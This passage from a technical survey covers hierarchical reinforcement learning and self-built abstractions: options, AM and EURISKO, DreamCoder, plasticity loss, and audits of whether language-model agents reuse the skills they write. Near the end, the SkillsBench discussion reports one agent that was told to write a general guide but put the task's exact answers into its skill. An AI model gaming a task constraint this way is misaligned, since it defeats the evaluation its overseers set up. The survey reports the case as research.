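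Fruit, Pirotta and colleagues (2017) point out in *Regret Minimization in MDPs with Options without Prior Knowledge* that guarantees of this kind, which concern the choice among options, are hard to translate into guarantees about the underlying problem of primitive actions. A rival method avoided this difficulty but needed to know in advance how each option's duration and reward varied. Their own method doesn't need this knowledge, but it incurs some extra regret, which is negligible in some situations but not all.

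### The cost of finishing what you started

Even a well-chosen option can become a bad choice halfway through. A robot that always finishes "go to the east door" will wait behind a bed that a nurse has wheeled into its path, even if the west door is open. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) showed that an agent can do better than it expected from its plan if it interrupts an option when a better one becomes available.

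*On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Jing, 2026) splits the reward an agent loses by committing to options into two parts. Execution suboptimality is the reward it loses by finishing each option when it could choose again at every step. Policy suboptimality is the further reward it loses because it learned its high-level policy on the assumption that it would finish each option. If the agent instead chooses again at every step, it removes only the first loss. To remove the second, it has to learn a new high-level policy.

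Their example is a grid in which the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. At certain squares, there is a 50% chance that the agent gets moved an extra step, which may make a different option the better choice. The options stay the same throughout, and only the high-level policy and the rule for switching change:

| High-level policy learned for | Agent finishes each option | Agent chooses again at every step |
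|---|---|---|
| Finishing each option | −12 | −11 |
| Choosing again at every step | −14 | −8 |

An agent that learns a policy for running each option to completion, and then executes it that way, scores −12. Letting that agent choose again at every step saves one step on average, which is the execution suboptimality. Learning a policy for choosing at every step saves another three, which is the policy suboptimality. The worst score, −14, comes from a policy that relies on switching options partway through, run by an agent that must finish each option.

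Liu and Jing prove that the four scores always come in this order, allowing for ties, in a two-level hierarchy with fixed options. With more levels, choosing again at every step can make things worse, because an option may serve a different reward from the policy above it. One way to restore the guarantee is to let the higher level choose directly from everything available to the levels below. This is a problem for an agent that builds options from other options, because it lengthens the list of choices at the top, which the hierarchy was supposed to keep short.

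Liu and Jing also tested agents that learned their own options in a four-room grid. In one setting with eight options, where a random slip could occur on a third of moves, agents that finished every option took 28.9 steps on average to reach the goal. The same policies took 23.4 steps when the agents chose again at every step, and policies trained for choosing at every step took 16.8. Both changes reduced the average in all twelve settings they tried, although results varied widely between runs. On a simulated running robot, a similar change in training improved results by only 0.5% with two options and 7.4% with eight, which was small compared with the differences between runs.

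Committing to options still helped during training. In the learning curves that Liu and Jing highlight, agents that chose again at every step from the beginning learned less well. This fits Nachum and colleagues' finding that agents explore better when they keep to one course for several steps. An agent can get both benefits by committing to options while it gathers experience and choosing freely once it has learned. But it then decides at every step, so options no longer reduce the number of decisions it makes.

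### Earning back the cost of discovery

Abel proposes that an abstraction should preserve near-optimal behaviour, take little effort to construct, and reduce the time spent on planning or learning. The strongest results in favour of options concern the first and third requirements, and most of them assume the agent is given the useful structure. An agent that has to find the structure itself must also spend effort on the search. Klissarov and colleagues consider the central question to be whether the benefits outweigh that effort, and over what period.

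We can extend Minton's formula to answer this for a single option. Let C be the cost of discovering the option and learning its model, s the saving on a task where it helps, p the fraction of tasks where it helps, and c the cost per task of having it among the choices. After N tasks, the agent's net saving is

N(ps − c) − C.

The option from the earlier example takes 10,000 steps to learn and saves 2,000 when it helps. Suppose it helps with one task in ten, and keeping it takes 50 steps per task. The average net saving then falls to 150 steps per task, so the agent needs 67 tasks to recover the 10,000 steps. If the option helps with only one task in forty, the average saving equals the 50 steps spent keeping it, and the agent never recovers the 10,000 steps.

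A growing library affects every term in this formula. If old options make new ones easier to learn, as Sutton hopes, C falls. But c rises unless the agent can quickly narrow the list to the few options that matter. As options become more specialised, p tends to fall, so each option has to save more when it does help. Researchers can measure how often language-model agents reuse their stored skills.

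The world also limits N, because an option is worth keeping only while it still works. Sutton expects that in a big world the agent will have to keep revising what it knows. If the hospital changes its layout after every 50 tasks and the robot has to relearn its options each time, an option that takes 67 tasks to make up for the effort of learning it will never do so.

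## Whether agents can build new abstractions on old ones and keep learning

An option can be worth having even if the agent cannot build anything further from it. For abstractions to compound, the agent must be able to use each one to build the next, and it must still be able to learn after many rounds. Programs that build new concepts from their own concepts date from the 1970s, and one early program started with sets and reached prime numbers before it stalled.

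### How AM got from sets to primes

That program was AM, which Douglas Lenat wrote for his doctoral thesis. As Lenat (1979) explains in *AM article for AI Handbook*, AM explored elementary mathematics by defining new objects and operations, gathering data about them and making conjectures that connected them. It started with 115 concepts, including sets and lists but not numbers, and a few hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb about what to try next.

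Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, traces AM's best-known discoveries, having rebuilt part of the program at MIT.

1. **Same size.** AM had a test for whether two lists were equal. It found very few equal lists, so it loosened the test and obtained a new one, for whether two lists have the same length.
2. **Numbers.** A heuristic called CANONIZE looked for a standard form that would make any two lists of the same size equal. It replaced every element with the symbol T, so any list of three things became T, T, T. Lenat named these standard lists "Numbers".
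3. **Arithmetic.** AM restricted its existing operations to the standard lists, which gave it addition and multiplication. For instance, joining T, T to T, T, T makes a list of five.
4. **Primes.** AM found that some factorisations contain exactly two numbers. It made these a category of their own and looked at which numbers produced them, which led it to the primes.
5. **Sums of primes.** AM restricted addition to primes and found that the results matched the even numbers. It then proposed Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which dates from 1742.

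AM made each new concept from something it already had and, as Haase points out, turned each regularity into a concept it could use again. If it had only recorded how often factorisations come in pairs, it would not have had the primes to add together.

### Why AM stalled

AM built new concepts on old ones, but it could not invent new heuristics for finding them. Lenat came to think that AM failed because each new field it opened up needed powerful heuristics of its own. The heuristics it had took it as far as number theory, but it needed others to get much further.

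Lenat's first remedy was to treat heuristics as one more subject for AM to explore. This proved much harder than he expected, for a reason that also explained AM's early success. AM stored each concept as a short program in the language Lisp and made new concepts through small edits to the code, such as replacing one function with another. These edits often produced good mathematics because Lisp and mathematics are closely related. For example, editing a multiplication program to use the same number for both inputs gives squaring. But Lenat reports in *EURISKO* (1983) that similar edits to a heuristic nearly always produced a useless or harmful rule.

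In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown conclude that the choice of representation is crucial to the discoveries such programs make, and ask where the meaning of the discovered concepts lies. A person who reads T, T, T as "three" draws on a lifetime of arithmetic. The designers of Lisp also deserve some credit for AM's results, because many short programs in their language were already interesting mathematics.

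Another explanation, from Haase, is that a discovery program can continue only if it can use the concepts it forms to form more, a condition he calls closure. CANONIZE did not meet this condition. It took AM from sets to numbers but never worked again, because it could recognise only a few simple ways of changing a list, and the numbers it produced had no internal structure for it to work on. Haase's own program, Cyrano, represented each number as a class, such as the class of all lists with five elements, so that it could later group those classes into larger ones. As of 1987, it had not yet done so, though Haase expected it to.

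OaK meets the closure condition in principle, since its agent can combine any features into a new feature. But the possible combinations multiply with every round, so a program that meets the condition needs good heuristics to choose among them, which is the problem Lenat identified.

Both explanations may be right, but nobody tested them properly at the time. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because researchers did not run follow-up studies to find out what caused its successes and failures. Haase's partial reconstruction provides some of that missing analysis.

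### EURISKO and the invention of heuristics

Lenat designed AM's successor, EURISKO, to invent heuristics as well as concepts. He gave it a new language that split each heuristic into dozens of labelled parts, such as a quick test of whether it might apply, a slower test of whether it did, and the actions to take. A small change to one part now usually produced another meaningful heuristic. EURISKO also treated heuristics as concepts, so one heuristic could modify another.

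The program gave each concept a worth between 0 and 1,000. It repeatedly chose a topic, a task within it, and heuristics that might help. Afterwards it reviewed what had happened and adjusted its ratings.

EURISKO's most famous success came in Traveller, a wargame in which players spend a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships under more than 100 pages of rules. EURISKO won the American national tournament in 1981, although nobody connected with the project had ever played. The organisers changed the rules in ways that removed most of the fleet's unusual advantages, but EURISKO won again in 1982 with a different fleet.

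In simulated battles, EURISKO found that a ship could carry enough armour to make energy guns harmless. As ships with these guns kept losing, the guns' rating fell from 500 to 100. EURISKO then formed a heuristic that a weapon which cannot hit anything at one of the ranges is probably not worth buying in large numbers. Lenat considered this a good rule, even though armour was the main reason the guns had failed.

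The victories are better evidence of skilful search than of building new abstractions on old ones. Lenat added 146 concepts to EURISKO by hand before it could design fleets, and the journalist George Johnson notes that it had "some help from its inventor" in discovering its principles. The tournament results also don't show how many of the useful heuristics came from heuristics it had invented earlier.

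Lenat reports that many of EURISKO's "new" concepts turned out to be equivalent to ones it already had, and that it always introduced bugs when it tried to rewrite the code that controlled its own operation. EURISKO also ran out of things to try within the fixed setting of Traveller, a problem much like POET's, so after some days it merged that topic back into its general work on games.

### How DreamCoder turns solutions into a library

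DreamCoder is a more recent system that builds concepts from its own concepts, and its experiments measure how much this helps. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, gave it sets of problems to solve by writing programs. For a list-processing problem, it sees a few examples of inputs and outputs and has to find a program that produces them. It works in a repeating cycle:

1. **Wake.** DreamCoder tries to solve the problems with the functions in its library, starting with the programs it considers most likely. It keeps up to five of the best solutions to each problem.
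2. **Abstraction.** It looks for pieces that its solutions have in common and adds the most useful ones to the library as new functions.
3. **Dreaming.** It trains a neural network, called a recogniser, to look at a problem and predict which functions will help. Half the training examples are problems it solved while awake. The other half are "dreams", which it makes by generating random programs from its library and using what they do as new problems.

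In the abstraction step, DreamCoder looks for the library L that minimises

length(L) + Σₓ length(shortest version of the solution to x that uses L).

The sum runs over the solved problems x. Suppose six solutions share a piece that is 10 symbols long. Writing it out each time takes 60 symbols, while storing it once and calling it by a one-symbol name takes 16. If only one solution used the piece, storing it would take 11 symbols instead of 10, so DreamCoder would leave it out. DreamCoder actually measures length in terms of probability, but the trade-off is the same.

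Common pieces are often hidden, because two programs can do similar things with different code. For example, one program might double every number in a list and another might subtract 1 from each. Both apply an operation to every element, but the shared pattern appears only after the programs are rewritten. In one such case, there were about 10¹⁴ possible rewritings. DreamCoder represented all of them compactly within minutes and extracted `map`, a standard function that applies a given operation to every element of a list.

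New functions make programs shorter but add choices at each point, as options do in a blind search. The recogniser rules out most of those choices, so the agent can keep a large library without considering all of it for every problem.

### A sorting program built in layers

DreamCoder learned to sort lists by building new functions from ones it had already learned. It first learned `filter`, which keeps only the elements of a list that pass a test. It used `filter` to build a function that finds the largest element, then used that to build one that finds the nth largest. To sort a list, it took the nth largest element for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

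It found this program after six cycles, in less than 10 minutes of search. The program needs only five function calls, compared with 32 in the original language. Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search for the longer version would take more than 10⁷² years. The early functions therefore made it feasible to find a later one, which is what compounding requires.

Ellis and colleagues describe the nth-largest function as four layers deep. They name learned functions for only three of those layers, so the fourth may be the starting language or a function they don't mention.

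DreamCoder worked in eight domains, including text editing, drawing, building towers from blocks, and finding equations. Before learning, it solved 3.7% of 108 text-editing problems within a 10-minute limit. Afterwards it solved 79.6%, and its average search time fell from 235 seconds to 40. On the tower problems, it learned adjustable routines for arches, staircases and bridges, which Ellis and colleagues compare to Sutton's options.

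To find out which parts of the system mattered, they tested versions without the recogniser, versions that could not add library functions, and versions that stored whole solutions instead of extracting common pieces. In every domain, the full system solved more unfamiliar problems than any of these versions. In drawing and tower building it solved nearly all of them, while none of the others solved more than 60%. This is good evidence that new functions helped and that choosing the right pieces to store mattered.

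The number of problems solved rose with the depth of the library, with a correlation of 0.79. It also rose with library size, but the relationship was weaker. Depth and performance could both increase just because training went on longer, so the correlation can't show how much depth itself contributed. Among versions with equally deep libraries, those with a recogniser still did better.

### What people supplied to DreamCoder

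Like AM, DreamCoder benefited from a well-chosen starting language. In the main list-processing experiments, that language already included `map` and other powerful functions. For drawing, it had commands for moving a pen, along with loops and arithmetic on angles.

Ellis and colleagues also tested DreamCoder with less built-in knowledge. Starting with arithmetic and basic list functions, it learned to express 93% of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities. It first built vector operations and then a general pattern for inverse-square laws, which it used for gravity and electrical force. In another test, they gave it a small part of the 1959 version of Lisp and a basic form of recursion, which lets a function call itself. It solved all 20 introductory programming problems and reinvented many standard functions, including `map`. This took about five days on 64 processors, or nearly a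 year of processor time.

These tests weaken the objection that the starting language accounted for all of DreamCoder's success. But people chose the problems, usually between 100 and 200 in each domain, and DreamCoder learned each domain separately. The 20 programming problems resembled exercises from a beginners' course, so they probably favoured the same functions that programmers find useful. We don't know how well DreamCoder would do with problems that people hadn't selected and organised.

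DreamCoder also could not usefully extend its supply of problems. Its dreams were new problems, but it used them only to train the recogniser. New library functions came from solutions to problems people had supplied. Once it had solved nearly all the drawing and tower problems, another layer would have helped it little. Ellis and colleagues call agents that generate their own problems an important next step.

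### How many levels an agent can learn at once

A function in DreamCoder's library behaves the same way after DreamCoder builds other functions on top of it. Options in a hierarchical agent usually keep changing, because the agent improves them while it learns how to use them.

Suppose the hospital robot has an upper policy that chooses destinations and a lower policy that drives. At first, only 300 of the lower policy's 1,000 attempts to reach the east door succeed. With practice, its success rate rises to 90%. After another 200 attempts, the upper policy's records contain 480 successes in 1,200 attempts. The early records were accurate when the robot collected them, but they are now stale and pull the estimated success rate down to 40%. If another route works 60% of the time, the upper policy will prefer it and gather little new evidence about the door.

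Klissarov and colleagues list this problem, called non-stationarity, among the main challenges of discovering options. Researchers have tried several remedies:

- **Discard old experience.** The upper policy learns only from recent attempts. This keeps its information current but wastes data.
- **Train one level at a time.** The agent finishes the lower policy and freezes it before training the upper one. The lower policy then cannot adapt to new uses or to changes in the world.
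- **Relabel old instructions.** HIRO, the two-level method from the Ant experiments, replaces each old instruction with one that would make the current lower policy likely to take the same actions. If the robot set out for the door but drove to the window, HIRO might change the recorded instruction to "go to the window".
- **Assume the lower level succeeded.** Hierarchical actor-critic, which Andrew Levy and colleagues published in 2019, replaces the requested destination with the place the robot actually reached. The upper policy learns as though the lower one were already perfect. The method also tests some destinations and penalises the upper policy for choosing ones that the lower policy cannot reach.

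Levy and colleagues used hierarchical actor-critic to train three levels at once on simulated robot tasks. The mathematics of a multi-level version of option-critic allows any number of levels, with options choosing among lower-level options. In both methods, however, the designer sets the number of levels. The agent learns what to do at each level but does not add a level when it needs one.

Adding levels also leaves less experience for the top one. If each level makes one decision for every ten at the level below, a million primitive actions provide 100,000 decisions for the first level of options, 10,000 for the next and only 10 for the fifth. A change in the lowest policy can also make the data recorded at every higher level out of date. Training the levels mostly in sequence could reduce this problem, but OaK is supposed to keep learning at all of them.

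Among AM, EURISKO, DreamCoder and these hierarchical agents, the greatest explicitly documented depth is the four layers in DreamCoder's sorting library. AM's path to sums of primes has five steps in the list above, but these are definitions rather than layers of working code, and Lenat interpreted some of the results along the way. The Darwin Gödel Machine made many successive changes to itself, but later changes did not necessarily use earlier ones. Four layers are enough to show that agents can build new abstractions on old ones, but they provide little evidence about whether the fortieth layer would be easier to build than the fourth.

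### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

An agent that keeps adding layers has to keep learning, and neural networks have two separate problems with this. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on something new damages what it learned before. The same weights serve many purposes, so adjusting them for a new ward may cause the robot to get lost in the old one. The other is loss of plasticity, in which the network gradually becomes worse at learning anything new, even when forgetting is acceptable.

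Forgetting can break the lower layers of a stack, since an option for delivering parcels fails if the robot forgets how to open doors. Loss of plasticity prevents the agent from adding more layers. A common remedy for forgetting is to keep practising on old examples, as DreamCoder's recogniser does, but this takes more computing resources as the agent's history grows.

The standard evidence on plasticity comes from *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), by Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Sutton. They turned ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, into a long series of tasks. In each task, the same network learned to tell apart a new pair of object types, such as cats and houses, from 1,200 training pictures, and was then tested on 200 others. The tasks were equally difficult on average, so a network that kept its ability to learn should have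 done equally well throughout.

Well-tuned networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a simple linear network, or worse. An earlier account of the work, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, 2023), reports a drop from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th.

In another experiment, an 18-layer network learned to recognise 100 kinds of object, with five new kinds added at a time. Dohare and colleagues kept training it on the old kinds too, so that forgetting would not distort the result. They compared it with a network trained from scratch at every stage. At first the continuing network did better, which suggests that its earlier learning helped. After 40 kinds, it began to fall behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower.

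The failure was worse in reinforcement learning. A simulated four-legged robot learned to walk with PPO, a widely used training algorithm, while researchers changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. The robot did well until the first change and then got steadily worse. Even when the friction stayed the same, its performance improved for only about 3 million steps before collapsing. After 20 million steps it failed in every attempt. PPO learns only from experience gathered with its current policy. Juliani and Ash (2024) note in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* that plasticity loss has received less attention in this setting.

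Many units in the failing networks had become dormant, meaning they almost never responded to any input. Others had become too similar to one another to contribute separate information. In a test with handwritten digits, networks with 10,000 units per layer lost less plasticity than smaller ones, but they still lost some. Several standard training techniques, including the Adam optimiser and dropout, made the problem worse.

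### How continual backpropagation works

Ordinary training starts with random weights and adjusts them by backpropagation, which works out how each weight affected the network's error. The initial randomness gives the network a variety of units, but that variety declines with training. Dohare and colleagues propose continual backpropagation, which restores variety by occasionally replacing a unit that contributes little.

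The algorithm keeps a running score u for every unit and updates it at each training step:

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 · |h| · Σ|w|

Here h is the unit's output and the sum covers the weights w on its outgoing connections. If a unit outputs 0.5 and has outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4, its contribution at that step is 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. A unit gets a low score if its output is usually near zero or its outgoing weights are small.

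The algorithm gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the new unit has no effect on the network's output at first. The new unit also starts with the lowest possible score, so the algorithm protects it from replacement until it has had time to become useful. Replacements are rare. In the experiment with 100 kinds of object, the algorithm replaced one unit in a 512-unit layer about once every 200 updates.

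This small change kept the picture-recognition networks learning throughout the experiments and eliminated the loss of accuracy in the 18-layer network. The walking robot also kept improving, but the researchers had to add L2 regularisation, a mild penalty on large weights, because continual backpropagation alone was too sensitive to its settings. With L2 regularisation alone, the network trained on the series of picture tasks continued to improve over at least 5,000 tasks. L2 regularisation alone helped less on the walking task because it made the weights so small that the robot could not commit to good behaviour.

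Continual backpropagation does not fully solve forgetting. It scores each unit by its recent contribution, and a unit's score falls below 1% of its earlier value after 500 updates without activity. Suppose one unit in the hospital robot's network matters only during a fire alarm. It may look useless for months, and the algorithm could replace it before the robot needs it again. Low-level features are safer if many higher-level skills use them often, but specialised ones remain at risk.

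The experiments also test whether a network can learn a series of mostly separate tasks, which is easier than building each solution from the last. A network could learn its 5,000th pair of objects as well as its first without building any new concepts on earlier ones. A network that keeps learning must preserve its plasticity to build new abstractions on old ones, but plasticity alone is not enough.

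Work since 2024 has not settled the matter. Lewandowski and colleagues still had trouble with deep nonlinear networks in 2025, and The Tech reports that in May 2026 Sutton described continual backpropagation and meta-learning as solutions that were only beginning to take shape. Many language-model agents avoid the problem by leaving the network's weights unchanged and storing new skills outside the network as text or code.

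## Whether language-model agents reuse the skills they write

Further training does not alter skills stored outside the network, but a skill helps only if the agent later finds it and applies it to another task. The first researchers to search agents' logs for such reuse found far less than the agents' rising success rates had suggested.

### How Voyager builds its library

Voyager, which Guanzhi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the founding example of an agent whose language model writes its own skill library. It plays Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials, make tools from them, and use the tools to gather better materials. The language model, GPT-4, acts by writing short programs in JavaScript. Each skill goes through four steps:

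1. Write. The model picks a task, such as making a stone pickaxe, and writes a program for it. If the program fails, the model reads the error messages and the state of the game, then revises the program.
2. Store. Another call to the model checks whether the task succeeded. If it did, Voyager saves the program together with an embedding of its description. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
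3. Retrieve. When a new task comes up, Voyager finds the five stored programs whose embeddings match it best and adds them to the model's prompt.
4. Run. The model writes a new program, which can call the retrieved ones as subroutines.

The last step lets skills build on one another, as the functions in DreamCoder's library do. A program for making an iron pickaxe can call earlier programs for mining stone and smelting ore.

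When Voyager ran without its skill library, its progress levelled off in the later stages of the game. In another test, the agent started in a new world with an empty inventory and four unfamiliar tasks. It needed about 20 rounds of prompting per task with the library and about 30 without it.

The second test is good evidence that skills can carry over to new tasks. But Minecraft suits a skill library unusually well, because nearly every advanced tool requires the same few early steps. The designers also counted rounds of prompting, which may differ in the amount of computation they take. And we can't tell from the comparison which programs the agent reused.

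### Counting reuse in TroVE

Two systems for mathematics, TroVE and LEGO-Prover, followed in 2024. Both have a library of self-written tools, and their papers reported higher accuracy than simpler methods. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) examined whether the systems reused those tools.

TroVE answers word problems by writing Python programs. For each problem it generates 15 programs, of which five ignore its library of functions, five add a new function to it, and five use a function already stored there. It then picks the answer by majority vote.

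Berlot-Attwell and colleagues ran TroVE on 3,201 questions from MATH, a standard set of mathematics problems. By the end, its libraries contained just 15 functions it had written. It reused only two of them in correct solutions: a test for perfect squares once and a test for prime numbers twice. The count excludes statements that import standard Python packages, which the model might have written anyway.

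They then switched off the library but still generated 15 programs per problem. Accuracy rose in three of the four subjects they tested, for example from 25.8% to 29.0% in number theory, and fell slightly in geometry. The gains TroVE's designers reported therefore probably came from voting over many attempts. The library lowered accuracy on most subjects because it used up attempts that could have gone to solving the problem directly.

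### Direct and soft reuse in LEGO-Prover

LEGO-Prover writes proofs in Isabelle, a formal language whose proofs a computer can check. Its prover attempts problems and requests lemmas that might help. Its evolver tries to prove those lemmas and to make existing ones more useful. Both use a shared library.

The designers' tests produced more than 20,000 lemmas. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues examined the logs the designers released and found that only 1,233 of these lemmas, about 6%, reached the prover during a final, successful attempt. Exactly one lemma appeared word for word in two proofs.

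A lemma could still be useful as a template to adapt. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, therefore reran LEGO-Prover with newer language models and looked for two kinds of reuse. Direct reuse means that the same lemma, or at least its name, appears in the proofs of two or more problems. Soft reuse means that two or more proofs contain edited versions of the lemma.

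To measure soft use, they calculated how much of a lemma someone would have to change to find it inside a proof:

share changed = (words deleted or replaced) ÷ (words in the lemma)

Extra words in the proof don't count, because a lemma normally makes up only a small part of it. If a lemma has 20 words and 15 of them appear in the proof in the same order, the share changed is 5 ÷ 20, or 25%. Any two Isabelle texts have some words in common, so the researchers made the same calculation, as a baseline, for lemmas that LEGO-Prover had written but not retrieved and for unrelated lemmas written by people.

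With GPT-4o-mini, the system produced 189 successful proofs over three runs. Thirteen contained a retrieved lemma word for word, and 47 contained a retrieved lemma's name, so the model was able to use what it retrieved. But no lemma appeared word for word in more than one proof. Only one lemma's name did, and it belonged to a faulty step that an automatic repair program replaced before the proof passed. There was no direct reuse with GPT-4o or o3-mini.

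The soft measure gave a similar result. Retrieved lemmas resembled at least one proof more closely than unretrieved lemmas did, but the difference disappeared when the researchers required a close resemblance to two proofs. LEGO-Prover was writing lemmas that suited one problem and did not detectably help with the next.

### What an equal budget does to the comparison

LEGO-Prover nevertheless seemed to solve more problems than its baseline, Draft-Sketch-Prove, in which the model turns an informal proof into a formal one. The original comparison gave both methods the same number of attempts, but a LEGO-Prover attempt uses much more computing because the evolver runs alongside the prover. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues estimate that it uses about 6 times as much as a baseline attempt with GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini, and about 14 times as much with o3-mini.

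They reran the comparison on miniF2F, a collection of competition problems, using only part of it for the more expensive models. These are the average shares of problems solved:

| Model | Baseline | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, same computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, all problems | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o, 20% of problems | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| o3-mini, 10% of problems | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |

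With GPT-4o-mini, LEGO-Prover did worse than the baseline even before the adjustment. With GPT-4o, its lead shrank from 6 points to less than 1, within the normal variation between runs. With o3-mini, its lead of 8 points became a deficit of 4. An equal budget allowed LEGO-Prover only 4 attempts with o3-mini, against 50 for the baseline, so its library had little time to grow. The researchers therefore also gave the baseline more attempts. The baseline still matched or beat LEGO-Prover with the two GPT-4o models, but the researchers could not afford a full comparison with o3-mini.

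The two audits are strong evidence that TroVE and LEGO-Prover did not benefit from reusable libraries. They are weaker evidence about agents in general, partly because the language models tested are now old. There may also have been little to reuse across the problems. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that the MATH questions are too varied for a library to help, and that standard Python packages already cover what the questions have in common.

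How these systems create tools may also affect whether they reuse them. Much of LEGO-Prover's library starts as requests made while solving a single problem, whereas DreamCoder draws its functions from many solutions. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suggest combining language models with automatic rewriting like DreamCoder's, or training the models to produce more general tools.

### Skills written before the task

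Current agents can benefit from good skills that someone else provides. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 87 tasks, such as detecting network intrusions and analysing company filings. Each task comes with curated skills, which contributors took from public collections or wrote from their own expertise. The skills explain how to handle a class of problems and must not contain the answer to the task.

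Across 18 combinations of model and harness, curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. The gains were largest in natural science, at 28.8 points, and smaller in software engineering and mathematics, where models probably already know more of the standard procedures.

Li and colleagues also asked three agents to write their own skills. In the first session, an agent read the task and wrote one or more skills for it, with instructions not to solve the task itself. A fresh session of the same agent then tried to solve the task using only those skills. These are the resulting pass rates:

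| Agent | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Skills that the agents wrote themselves lowered the pass rate by 8.1 to 11.5 points, compared with 1.3 points in an earlier version of the benchmark.

The agents wrote these skills before attempting the task, so the experiment tests whether a model can write good instructions in advance, but not whether an agent would write useful skills after learning from experience. A model that doesn't know a procedure is unlikely to discover it by writing a manual. The lack of any improvement is therefore not surprising, though the losses are harder to explain.

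Li and colleagues looked for causes in a small number of runs, most chosen because the conditions gave very different results. In 10 of 12 runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the second session never opened or mentioned the skills. With Claude Code, time spent writing skills sometimes left less time for the task. In one run, the first session produced a correct 3D file but put it in a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task. The run ended while the agent was still writing the skill.

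When agents did use their skills, they sometimes repeated a mistake without checking it. One agent wrote that the measurements in a 3D scan were in millimetres and supplied a program to convert them. The agent in the next session relied on that program and reported a mass that was wrong by a factor of 1,000. The benchmark's maintainers later decided to accept the millimetre reading too, which weakens the example. The clearest success is no more reassuring, because the skill contained the answers to the task. The agent was supposed to write a general guide to fixing unstable web pages, but it listed the exact faulty parts of the page it had been given.

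These findings do not fully explain the losses with Codex and Gemini CLI. Skills an agent never opens can't help it, but they shouldn't make it 11 points worse either. The few runs with no usable result could account for at most about 1 point of the loss with Codex and 3 with Gemini CLI. The result is good evidence that self-written skills brought no benefit here, but the size of the harm may depend on how the researchers set up the two sessions.

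### The same test in finance

*Knowledge or Calculator?* (Bek, Bok and Sun, October 2026) avoids the problem of unopened skills. The study gave agents financial tasks, such as constructing a portfolio and estimating its losses in a crisis. In one condition, each agent had to write one to three skill documents, reload them, and then complete the task. The agents loaded their skills in 97.7% of cases.

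Across eight models, the average score on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.366 without skills, 0.371 with self-written skills and 0.528 with curated ones. The gain of 0.005 from self-written skills is too small to distinguish from no effect. Self-written skills also doubled the typical amount of text the models processed per task, from about 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to about 40,000.

Bek and colleagues then separated the two parts of the curated skills. The written instructions alone raised the score by 5.6 points, while the programs alone, which people had tested in advance, raised it by 19.5. Combining them did slightly worse than the programs alone, perhaps because the agents had only 12 turns and spent some of them reading. Most of the benefit therefore came from the programs, but the agents writing their own skills could produce only documents.

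In a smaller follow-up with four models, self-written documents raised scores by 3.9 points, and documents written by people raised them by 6.6 points more than that. Writing down a procedure first apparently helps models a little. But each skill lasted for only one task, so the agent could not make up for the effort of writing it by reusing it later.

### Skills distilled from past runs

A fairer test of accumulated experience lets the agent attempt tasks before it writes skills. Researchers have begun to build benchmarks for this. *SkillJuror* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) mentions SkillLearnBench, which evaluates methods for learning skills continually, and SkillGen, which produces skills from successful and failed runs.

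In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, published in August 2026, Jiang, Huang and colleagues recorded agents' attempts at command-line and other computer tasks, then turned each group of five attempts into two forms of help. One was a cleaned-up record of what the agent had done, which they call workflow memory. The other was a skill, a short procedure condensed from the same attempts. They then compared agents that had the record, the skill or neither.

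Agents with a skill succeeded 61.9% of the time, compared with 59.1% for agents with no help and 55.9% for those with workflow memory. The lead over workflow memory is statistically reliable, though its size is uncertain. The skills and the workflow memory came from the same attempts, so the difference in success must come from condensing the experience. Long records often distracted agents with dead ends, and agents given these records ran out of time more than twice as often as agents with skills.

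Results varied widely around this average, depending on the attempts each skill was based on. On the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2, Codex succeeded 59.4% of the time without a skill. A skill based on five successful attempts raised this to 75.5%, while one based on five failures lowered it to 51.6%. With a skill based on three successes and two failures, Gemini CLI succeeded 74.6% of the time if the model writing the skill was told which attempts had worked, and 40.0% if it wasn't. An agent that cannot tell whether it succeeded may therefore fill its library with harmful skills.

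This is much better evidence for learning from experience than SkillsBench provides, but it has two limits. Jiang and colleagues collected the attempts task by task and tested the skills on matched tasks, so an agent may have gained mostly by repeating familiar work rather than by applying a skill to a different task. The comparison with unaided agents also doesn't account for the five earlier attempts. An unaided agent given six attempts could keep the best result, which might work better than using the skills if it could tell which result was correct.

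### Why relevant skills can do harm

Jiang and colleagues also used a language model to classify how each skill had affected a run. In 65.7% of cases, the skill mainly gave the agent a reliable procedure, such as an order of steps or a check to make before finishing. It supplied missing knowledge in only 4.5% of cases. Failures to set up the computing environment fell from 5.3% of runs to 0.2%, but agents still made many errors of logic. These percentages depend on the model's classifications, so they are rough estimates.

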